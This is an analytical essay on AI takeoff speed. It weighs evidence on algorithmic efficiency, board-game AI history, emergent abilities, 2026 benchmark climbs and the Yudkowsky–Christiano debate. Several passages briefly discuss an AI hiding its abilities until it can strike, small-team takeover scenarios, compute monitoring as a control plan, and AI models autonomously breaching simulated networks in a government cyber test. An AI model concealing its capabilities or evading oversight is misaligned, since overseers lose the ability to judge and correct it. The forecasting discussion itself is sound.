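A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose advantage over the older one grows as developers use more computation. Suppose a new method's advantage grows as computation to the power 0.2. If developers increase the computation in their training runs 100,000-fold, the advantage becomes ten times as large (100,000^0.2 = 10) without any new ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that training budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the 100,000-fold scale-up takes about eight years. Anyone comparing each year's best model with the old method would measure an efficiency gain of about 33% every year, and might well conclude that researchers were steadily making small discoveries.

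The team's figures depend heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no improvement over time when measured against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

Forethought uses an earlier version of the team's results to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute grew with the industry's, doubling about every seven months. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months. The transformer still accounts for most of the 155-fold gain.

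A commenter on a later essay by Byrnes points out that Ho's data include models from different dates that used similar amounts of computation, so his method might have been able to separate the effect of new ideas from that of more computation. But the commenter adds that the newest models in the data also tend to be the largest, so any estimate of the two effects would be very noisy. Ho largely accepts the criticism. In his review for Epoch AI, he writes that "almost all existing estimates of software progress were misleading", although he doesn't think one small study settles the matter.

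A smooth curve of rising efficiency is therefore poor evidence that progress comes from many ideas, because the rise may include a single large discovery. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's efficiency advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets, which equals four years of progress at Ho's average rate. That average includes the transformer's own contribution, so earlier progress was probably slower, and the transformer was probably worth more than four years of it.

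### Estimates for recent years

Most newer estimates show faster progress than a halving every eight months. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a common scale and found a gain of about sixfold a year. Two other analyses of the data gave tenfold and twentyfold. The researchers had too little data to check whether the gains depended on scale.

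In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated how much less computation later models needed to match a leading model's ability. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a different average came to nearly 60-fold. Critics objected that the higher figure relied on starting points such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so almost any competent later model would look far more efficient by comparison. Leaving out two data points lowered the higher figure to about 44-fold and left the median unchanged.

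| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, with known causes only | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests | 6× (2× to 50×) |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with leading models | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Ho's 2026 review | Best guess for all kinds of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

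The row for Scher gives his overall best guess.

Some of these numbers differ because they measure different things. A developer can improve a model's test scores by training it on similar questions, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Catching up is also easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of its training computation. An estimate that counts only the small model's training will show a very large gain in efficiency, because it leaves out the computation used to train the large model.

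The most direct recent evidence comes from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some took considerably fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026), though a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the company's largest models may well have used more.

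Gundlach's account alone doesn't easily explain Kaplan's statement. A scale-dependent method brings further gains only if budgets grow, so it can't be the main cause of progress that came without much larger training runs. Ho had already noticed that AI improved over the previous year while training computation grew little.

That still doesn't show whether the recent gains came from many ideas or few. One big contributor is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which taught models to reason at length before answering. Forethought thinks this was probably the greatest single leap of the last few years. It also suspects the method depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems, by luck or skill, before training can reward it. The gains since 2024 could therefore be another case of one large idea that developers are still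 exploiting. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the gains that would show whether this is true.

### Better data

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet their designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, an argument he takes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Early developers trained on whatever text they could collect from the web. Developers now filter that text carefully, pay experts to write more, and use AI to generate examples of the tasks they care about. But Millidge sees signs that methods such as reinforcement learning and a new optimizer called Muon have begun to contribute more.

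In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tested the role of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest amount of compute they used, 10¹⁹ operations, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data increased efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

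The authors conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding them explains 88% of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate gains gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, while their combined gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold. As in Gundlach's experiments, the improvements yield less together than their separate gains suggest.

Data quality may also matter less in large models. Bad text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can learn from almost any text, and filtering too strictly leaves it with too little. Patel and Han think their experiment also understates the benefit of new designs, since many were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down. Ideas that show no benefit on eight chips may do a lot to help a 2026 model train reliably on 100,000 chips.

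If their result holds for large models, it supports Hanson on the size question. Better data comes from thousands of decisions about what to collect, remove and write, which is much more like getting the details of a city right than discovering a law of intelligence. The result would also fit feedback-driven progress. Greenblatt told Patel that many historical improvements in data look like things an automated researcher could find by training models on different collections and comparing the results.

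This may be weak evidence about intelligence in general, because most of this work would be irrelevant to a system that does not learn mainly by imitation, such as the one Byrnes expects.

### Does each method have a ceiling?

Byrnes uses the same evidence to argue for a sudden takeoff. Greenblatt had objected that a brain-like system should take years to develop, as LLMs did. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes asks how much of that time went into finding better learning algorithms. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected rule about size, such improvements have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows threefold for mixture of experts, 1.5-fold for the smaller refinements that Gundlach's team tested, and twofold for those it did not test.

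Byrnes thinks people who quote much faster rates are counting other things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is engineering that merely keeps up with new hardware. If a company buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck, its engineers may work for months to restore the old efficiency. That work is difficult, but anyone who counts both it and the extra chips as progress is counting the same gain twice. This kind of work also has a ceiling, since no chip can exceed 100% of its theoretical capacity. A commenter supported Byrnes with figures showing that large training runs used 30% of that capacity in 2019 and about 40% in 2024.

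As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price has fallen roughly 600-fold. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and engineering for 2.5. He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

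Byrnes infers that people who work on a machine-learning method soon get close to the best it can do with the data and hardware they have. If that is also true of the next paradigm, its first working version will have little room for slow improvement. Byrnes associates this premise with Christiano, although Christiano is the best-known gradualist. In 2018 Christiano thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and other software of 2017, could plausibly get near the state of the art in three years. Unlike Christiano, Byrnes makes an exception for new paradigms that are hard to find.

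Several readers thought Byrnes had undercounted. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested, and estimated that Muon alone gave about a twofold gain. A member of the team replied that the techniques were important, but that the paper was meant to explain an estimate that stopped in 2023. The same critic pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two 2023 models on one test while using about a tenth of the computation. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had far more books to train on, so the gain would come from data. He also says that he is not an expert on LLMs and that the comparison with a future paradigm is not very strong evidence.

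Even if Byrnes's count is right, the history of LLMs fits his premise better than his conclusion. By his figures, the learning algorithm behind GPT-2 was within about a factor of ten of today's best. Yet GPT-2 was close to a toy, and reaching the models of 2026 took another seven years of larger budgets, better data and reinforcement learning. People had most of the central idea early and still got gradual progress. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would need neither the data nor the budgets, but this is an assumption about a new paradigm, and measurements of LLMs cannot support it.

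### Who can use the gains

If the best methods help much only in very large training runs, small teams are at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone working with 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only a factor of about 20 from a decade of better algorithms, less than they gained from better chips. The largest developers gained a factor of thousands from better algorithms.

A small team might also fail to recognise a great idea. The transformer was only about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, and another method could be worse than its rivals at that scale but much better at larger ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Forethought adds that good ideas are easier to recognise with a large budget. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built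 one would be about 100 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2026 budgets, so somebody at a large company would probably notice it soon.

However, Gundlach's team detected the transformer's steeper slope with eight chips, so small groups can sometimes spot a scale-dependent method by testing it at several sizes and looking at the trend. But the team already knew which method to test, and a group with a hundred candidates would need a hundred such experiments.

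Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ operations seems more achievable for outsiders. If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million. A university could not come close to affording that, but many companies and governments could. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* raises this concern, because plans to control AI by monitoring the largest computers depend on nobody being able to do anything dangerous with smaller ones.

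However, the final training run is a small part of what it costs to lead. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably goes on serving customers, but the company also has to find and test its methods. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent progress. A small team that learned Anthropic's methods could perhaps afford to copy one of its models, but finding the methods would cost much more. Distillation likewise helps a team catch up with a stronger model but not overtake it.

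The same dependence on computation could slow down AI systems that do AI research. Economists use r for the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, so r is 2 if efficiency quadruples. If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and progress could explode without any new chips. Earlier estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they were too low in one respect, because they assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year instead of tenfold. But they were too high in another, because they credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, he now considers such an explosion less likely than he used to. Forethought argues that the evidence could point either way, because much larger computers may reveal methods that nobody can detect today.

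None of this rules out Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team finds a method that works on one gaming chip. But unlike the transformer, that method would have to show a decisive advantage at a size the team could afford, while going unnoticed by companies that can run the same experiment thousands of times.

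## Have AI capabilities jumped? Evidence from tests of AI systems

The sudden view is about what AI systems can do, and tests measure this more directly than the falling cost of training does. Researchers can also measure a gain in a test score by how many years of earlier progress it equals, as AI Impacts did for advances in telegraphs and bombs. The longest records come from board games, and both sides cite them.

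### Chess and Go

Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to better than the best human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The first complete program, from 1957, had a rating of about 800. No program's rating passed the best human's until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov was rated 2851. Progress was faster in the upper part of that range. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins in 1984 with a program rated 1631, a little better than an average player, and finds programs ahead of the best humans by 2005.

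Chess programs had been improving for years when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and they kept improving afterward, though most people saw the win as a sudden event. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. It finds only one notable jump, in 2008, equal to four years of progress. (The group's page on AGI gives 2007 and a bit over five years.) Part of the jump came from the testers' switch to faster computers just as a strong new program took the lead.

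Go looks more sudden. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play in 2017. But they reached advanced amateur ranks only around 2009, so the last part took about eight years. In 2012 and 2013 they still needed a four-stone head start to beat professionals. Yudkowsky stresses the final stretch, when in two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human. DeepMind did this by improving and simplifying the design, with no AI improving itself. He admits he would have lost money betting against such speed.

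Christiano's figure, which puts AlphaGo about ten years ahead of trend, supports Yudkowsky here. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage argued that the leap was smaller than it looked. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. He could find no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. On one graphics chip, AlphaGo was perhaps only slightly better than its rivals, and more hardware alone took it from amateur to professional strength. Brundage also cites a programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years. His prediction was off by about one year.

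These two accounts of the trend are hard to reconcile, probably in large part because they start from different points. Either way, the leap came from a rich company, so it is stronger evidence that progress can be sudden than that small groups can produce it.

Hanson objected that Go was too narrow to be much evidence about AGI. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compared a Go program to a single product, which one secretive team can sometimes improve a great deal. He argued that AGI would need abilities as varied as those of a whole nation's economy, and that nations grow much more steadily than firms. A commenter added the example of Arimaa, a board game whose champion had recently lost to a program. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year from many changes. A couple gave 80 points each, a few gave 25 to 35, and many gave less.

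### How far is it from skilled to superhuman?

Byrnes draws a different lesson from these programs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that getting AlphaZero, which learns from self-play alone, to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. He expects the same of brain-like AI.

Greenblatt estimates that roughly the same advance takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. He bases this partly on one training run of AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40, the program went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. By hour 40 it had used less than three times as much computation as by hour 15, and the improvement required no new inventions.

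He warns that a single training run can make the passage look too easy. Developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments towards the end of training, which gives a late boost, and a network of one fixed size is not the most efficient choice at every stage. He adds in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that the gains might be half as large or less if the program could not search ahead while playing. LLMs also seem to improve more slowly. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation of human scores on exams such as the LSAT, using perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective computation.

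Byrnes counts researchers' work, while Greenblatt counts computation. If developers keep increasing the computation in their largest training runs about fourfold a year, Greenblatt's factor of 30 to 300 would take between two and a half and four years. A developer with idle chips could make the same increase in days or weeks. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip can train a human-level system, Greenblatt's figure means 30 to 300 gaming chips, which would hardly delay anyone. The increase would be a real obstacle only if the first human-level system already needed a whole data centre. We can't settle the dispute from the games, because the answer depends on how much computation the new method needs at the start.

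Brundage made an observation that supports Byrnes's view. If DeepMind had tried the same algorithm 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman level in one jump. The later an idea is discovered, the more computing power is available to run it.

Chess shows that a system can improve very quickly during training yet barely change the long-run record of progress. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training. That training used about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, which implies a lead of about 100 rating points. The best programs on the Swedish rating list had been gaining about 54 points a year, so the lead equalled roughly two years of progress, or less if critics were right that the match settings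 handicapped Stockfish. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess programs had kept improving steadily for two decades after Deep Blue, so the new method had to beat them and not just people. LLMs could likewise be the strong existing systems that a new paradigm has to beat, if they are good enough by the time it arrives.

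The time AI takes to move through the range of human performance varies by task, and outside board games it has sometimes been short. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Brundage found that programs playing Atari video games were near human performance only around 2014 and 2015, and had surpassed it by 2016.

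Rapid progress can still be predictable. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-like programs on the game of Hex and found that low-compute experiments on small boards predicted performance on larger ones, though only people who already have the method can make that kind of forecast.

### When the scoring creates the jump

LLMs led to a different argument about jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks at which small models failed and larger ones succeeded, with little sign of improvement in between. On one arithmetic test, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no answers right, but the version with 13 billion parameters began to succeed. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models.

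Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often caused these apparent jumps. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of them involved one of two scores that give no partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 credit for answers that were nearly right, its arithmetic improved smoothly. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

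Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same at each step:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises by about the same amount from each row to the next. Someone who saw only the right column would think the model made no progress for three rows and then improved suddenly.

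Later work gave some support to both sides. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described how it predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of the computation, but it said some other abilities remained hard to predict. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found tests on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold. This happened even with scores that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain every case.

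An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. A customer who needs all ten steps done correctly gets little from a model that manages eight. Gradual gains on a score that gives partial credit may help a researcher predict the change, but the customer still goes from having no use for the system to relying on it.

### The steep climbs of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like puzzles with no instructions, so an AI has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1%. The best scores on the organisers' own setup then rose as follows.

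| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The first two scores come from a leaderboard reposted on the forum Elektrine and from *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The next three come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

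The rise between June and July looks most like a jump. Scores had gone up by 1.2 points in about ten weeks. At that rate, the next 28.7 points would have taken more than four and a half years, but they took less than eight weeks. However, the score had also multiplied by five in those ten weeks. If it had kept multiplying at that rate, it would have reached 30% about eleven weeks later than it did. The result therefore came more than four years earlier than expected from a linear trend, but less than three months earlier than expected from an exponential one, and ten weeks of data are far too few to tell which trend is the right comparison.

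There was also at least one score in between. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's earlier "Fable-class" models had reached around 20%, but in another article it said that Opus 5 quadrupled the record, which implies a previous best of about 7.5%. Opus 4.8 had also shown signs of progress. According to ARC Prize, it treated the puzzles as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had treated them as pictures, and it completed some early levels.

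ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes the curve steeper. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number a model takes, then squares the result. A model that completes every level scores 1% if it takes ten times as many actions as a person, and 25% if it takes twice as many. Early models failed to complete most levels, so the scoring explains only part of the rise.

The test setup affects scores about as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results for two setups. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, its earlier reasoning is preserved and condensed when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the first and 99.9% on the second. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already used similar settings to raise the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, which would have beaten Opus 5's score. Some of the ability evidently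 existed before it appeared in the standard scores.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test, show a similar climb with more data points. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, Grok 4 about 16% in July and Gemini 3 Pro about 31% in November. There's An AI For That lists 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 85% for GPT-5.5 in April. Without the scores in between, the rise from 3% to 85% would look like a sudden jump.

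The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% that October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra existed by early September, so the best score may have doubled in little more than two months, though an earlier Fable model could have scored somewhere in between. Over the whole 13 months, the best score doubled about every three months on average. This is extremely fast, but a first score, a last score and one in between are too few to show whether progress suddenly departed from its earlier trend.

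The sharpest contrast comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI can break into them. According to its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), both models compromised the hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had never compromised it. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

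This result also followed an earlier advance. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. An attack like this is a long chain of actions, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If the attack took 30 steps, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would complete it about 4% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance would complete it about 74% of the time. A count of the steps GPT-5.6 Sol completed would show how close it was to finishing. Whichever score is used, a company with a network to protect faces a real change when attacks go from never succeeding to always succeeding.

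Test designers also looked for tasks that AI could not yet do, so scores on all these tests started near zero, and people pay most attention to a test while its scores are climbing fastest. Picking such tests is therefore likely to produce steep curves whether or not AI as a whole has sped up.

### What the combined measures show

Measures that pool many tasks are less open to this problem. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, records how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, the doubling time seemed closer to four months.

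Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts scores from many tests on one scale. In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. The best score had therefore risen roughly 25 points in 20 months, which would have taken about three years at the old rate. This put the best models nearly a year and a half ahead of the old trend. But the lead built up over many releases from several companies, whereas AI Impacts' definition requires a particular advance to make the leap.

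Both measures show a steeper slope but no clear break, at least through 2025. They also show how scores on a single test can leap while general ability rises steadily. Scores are usually assumed to follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the test is too hard, rising quickly as models reach its level, and flattening near the top. As models steadily improve, their scores will therefore rise quickly on one test after another.

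The steep results of 2026 came after these analyses and may turn out to be part of a further acceleration. Averaging can also hide a jump, because an index of 40 tests would move only a little if an AI suddenly became excellent at one kind of work, even AI research.

The change of slope in 2024 roughly coincided with the shift to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt calls this a small paradigm shift. He cites OpenAI's statement that o3 used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1. Yet METR's trend stayed surprisingly smooth even as the source of the gains changed. He suspects this is because many separate improvements average out, as they do in other industries.

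This counts somewhat against the sudden view. Reasoning models were one of the largest changes in method since the transformer, yet they changed the slope of the trend without causing a sudden jump. They mostly benefited companies that were already ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI produced all the record scores of 2026 described above, using very large budgets, so none of those records came from a small team overtaking the industry.

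Byrnes can accept all of this evidence, because smooth progress in LLMs is weak evidence about when a different method will appear or how it will behave. In computer Go, for example, faster processors did little for programs between about 2000 and 2006 because the programs could not make good use of them, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. A trend line through those years would not have predicted the new search method of 2006 or the neural networks that followed.

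But other teams were also trying neural networks. Before AlphaGo's first victory became public, two researchers at Facebook had used them to raise their program by two or three amateur grades in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached an even higher rank. People following the new method had some months of warning that people watching only the old trend almost entirely missed.

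## What people say drives their judgement, and what their critics say

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued on and off for months from much the same evidence, and neither persuaded the other. Each side has theories about what misleads the other. These theories are limited evidence, and so are people's accounts of their own reasons. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, and those who write long comments on AI forums are an unusual group. An account deserves more weight if it includes a number that others can check, or if it embarrasses the person who gives it.

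### The sceptics' own reasons

*List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, lists the dispute over the size of the team that builds the first AGI separately from the dispute over discontinuity. Sceptics' explanations divide in a similar way. Hanson's and Benson-Tilsen's are about team size, since Hanson thinks intelligence is mostly specific tools and Benson-Tilsen thinks it takes many ideas about how to learn.

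Others accept much of what Byrnes says about the brain but still reject his scenario. One of his readers agreed that LLMs would not become AGI and that the brain has a better design. But this reader thought that understanding the physical world takes a huge network with many long-distance connections, which ordinary chips simulate badly, so someone with one or two chips could not build anything dangerous. This objection, which is to the small group and its modest resources, is shaky because the reader took some of the figures from a chatbot without checking them, including an estimate that matching the brain in this respect would take 5,000 modern chips.

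Christiano's reasons mostly concern small groups too. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He added that the more people have searched a field, the surer one can be that doing much better will take a lot.

Christiano made the point more personal the next year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. As evidence that Yudkowsky misjudges how science works, he cited both the small-group expectation and Yudkowsky's prediction that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle they later found. Byrnes at first reported Christiano as saying that the small-group expectation had already failed, which Christiano had not said, and corrected himself when a reader objected.

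Elsewhere Christiano wrote that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked "even more improbable and crazy" than it had in 2008. He thought the real question had become whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. That would still be a thirtyfold rise, so he disputes who would make the jump more than how fast it would happen. He lists several points of agreement with Yudkowsky, including that AI will probably go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, with "a real chance" of months.

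Christiano also argues that weaker versions would come first, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He is replying to Yudkowsky, who often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can strike. In Christiano's view, an AI able to design molecular machines would follow one that had done something slightly less impressive.

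Greenblatt gives the most precise estimate, a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips reaches superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of regulation. He calls the estimate roughly his own view and not a very stable one. In a real forecast he would go slightly higher, in deference to people who think the scenario is more likely.

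This 3% is not the chance that Byrnes is right. Byrnes expects developers to use something like ten H100s, which is well under the limit, but he allows up to two years for the rise. A small team that took six months would confirm most of his forecast but would not count toward Greenblatt's 3%.

Greenblatt says he expects a slower takeoff for three reasons. The first is what LLMs and machine learning have shown so far. The second is that he believes powerful AI will first appear on very large computers, which is a reason to doubt small teams. The third is that he thinks technologies usually start out bad, which is a reason to expect weak early versions. None of these reasons requires intelligence to have many parts, so evidence for a simple core would not by itself do much to change his mind.

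### How critics explain the sceptics

Yudkowsky thinks people trust institutions too much and are too suspicious of anyone who claims to see what institutions have missed. In the 2021 debate he applied this to machine translation. GPT-3 seemed to understand text so well that he thought much better translation had to be within reach. But he guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide were working on the problem, most of them adding small tweaks to beat the record by 1.2% and publish a paper. He thought people could overlook such an opportunity indefinitely.

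Christiano asked why researchers who can miss a big improvement in translation for years could not also miss the key to AGI, which would make progress slow and dull. He also asked why Yudkowsky would expect a shock from outside the mainstream in AGI if he did not expect one in translation. Yudkowsky answered only that he wasn't sure this was where they disagreed. Christiano's question was a good one, because a general failing of institutions should produce surprises in many fields, and he had offered to bet on almost any of them.

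Deference also explains Greenblatt badly. When he defers to others, it raises his estimate of a sudden jump.

Byrnes has a different explanation. He thinks researchers have come to treat LLMs as the only kind of AI. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, when asked directly whether AI methods might change a great deal before superintelligence, they say yes, of course, but they answer every other question as though nothing will change. His evidence is informal. He once opened the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that wasn't about today's LLMs and didn't assume they would grow smoothly into superintelligence. He suggests this may have happened because people had warned about future AI for decades, and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems the public could see for itself.

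One reader's reaction fits this explanation closely. After finishing the essay, the reader thought Byrnes was obviously correct and was dismayed at having needed to read it. Asked which argument had made the difference, the reader answered that AI need not descend from LLMs, and that the human brain shows the alternatives could learn from far less data. The reader said everyone else had been so focused on LLMs that "I just stopped thinking about that". The reader already knew all this, so a shift of attention seems to have been enough. However, someone who had already considered and dismissed other paradigms would have had less reason to write in.

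Greenblatt is a counterexample, since he says his view doesn't lean heavily on LLMs. He gives about a 65% chance that, if AGI arrives before 2035, scaled-up LLMs will have been the key to it. Byrnes could reply that people always deny relying on LLMs when asked directly. But Greenblatt also argues at length about how a brain-like system would develop, so he has clearly thought about the alternative.

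Tsvi Benson-Tilsen complains of something similar in people who are confident that AGI will come soon. He has often asked them to explain their reasoning, but he says this has mostly failed. In his reconstruction, they see AI doing more and more tasks and perhaps admit that it does badly on truly new ones. They then assume that current research will soon fix this, because the list of tasks keeps growing. He asks what justifies this assumption. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both think LLM researchers are taking something for granted, though they disagree about how many ideas are missing.

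The sceptics usually say they are following base rates. Christiano, for example, claims only that giant jumps are rare in crowded fields. He told Yudkowsky that surprising events prove little if Christiano would have given each a 10% chance. To do better, Yudkowsky would have to predict those events without doing worse on the 90% of cases in which nothing surprising happens.

It is fair to judge by base rates, but a base rate depends on which cases one counts. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander calls this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. Christiano prefers to compare AI with chess programs, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky prefers the atomic bomb, Bitcoin and AlphaGo. Alexander thinks both tried hard to avoid this but neither entirely succeeded. A sceptic who claims to be just following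 the base rate has already assumed that AI belongs in the same class as Christiano's examples.

### How critics explain the believers

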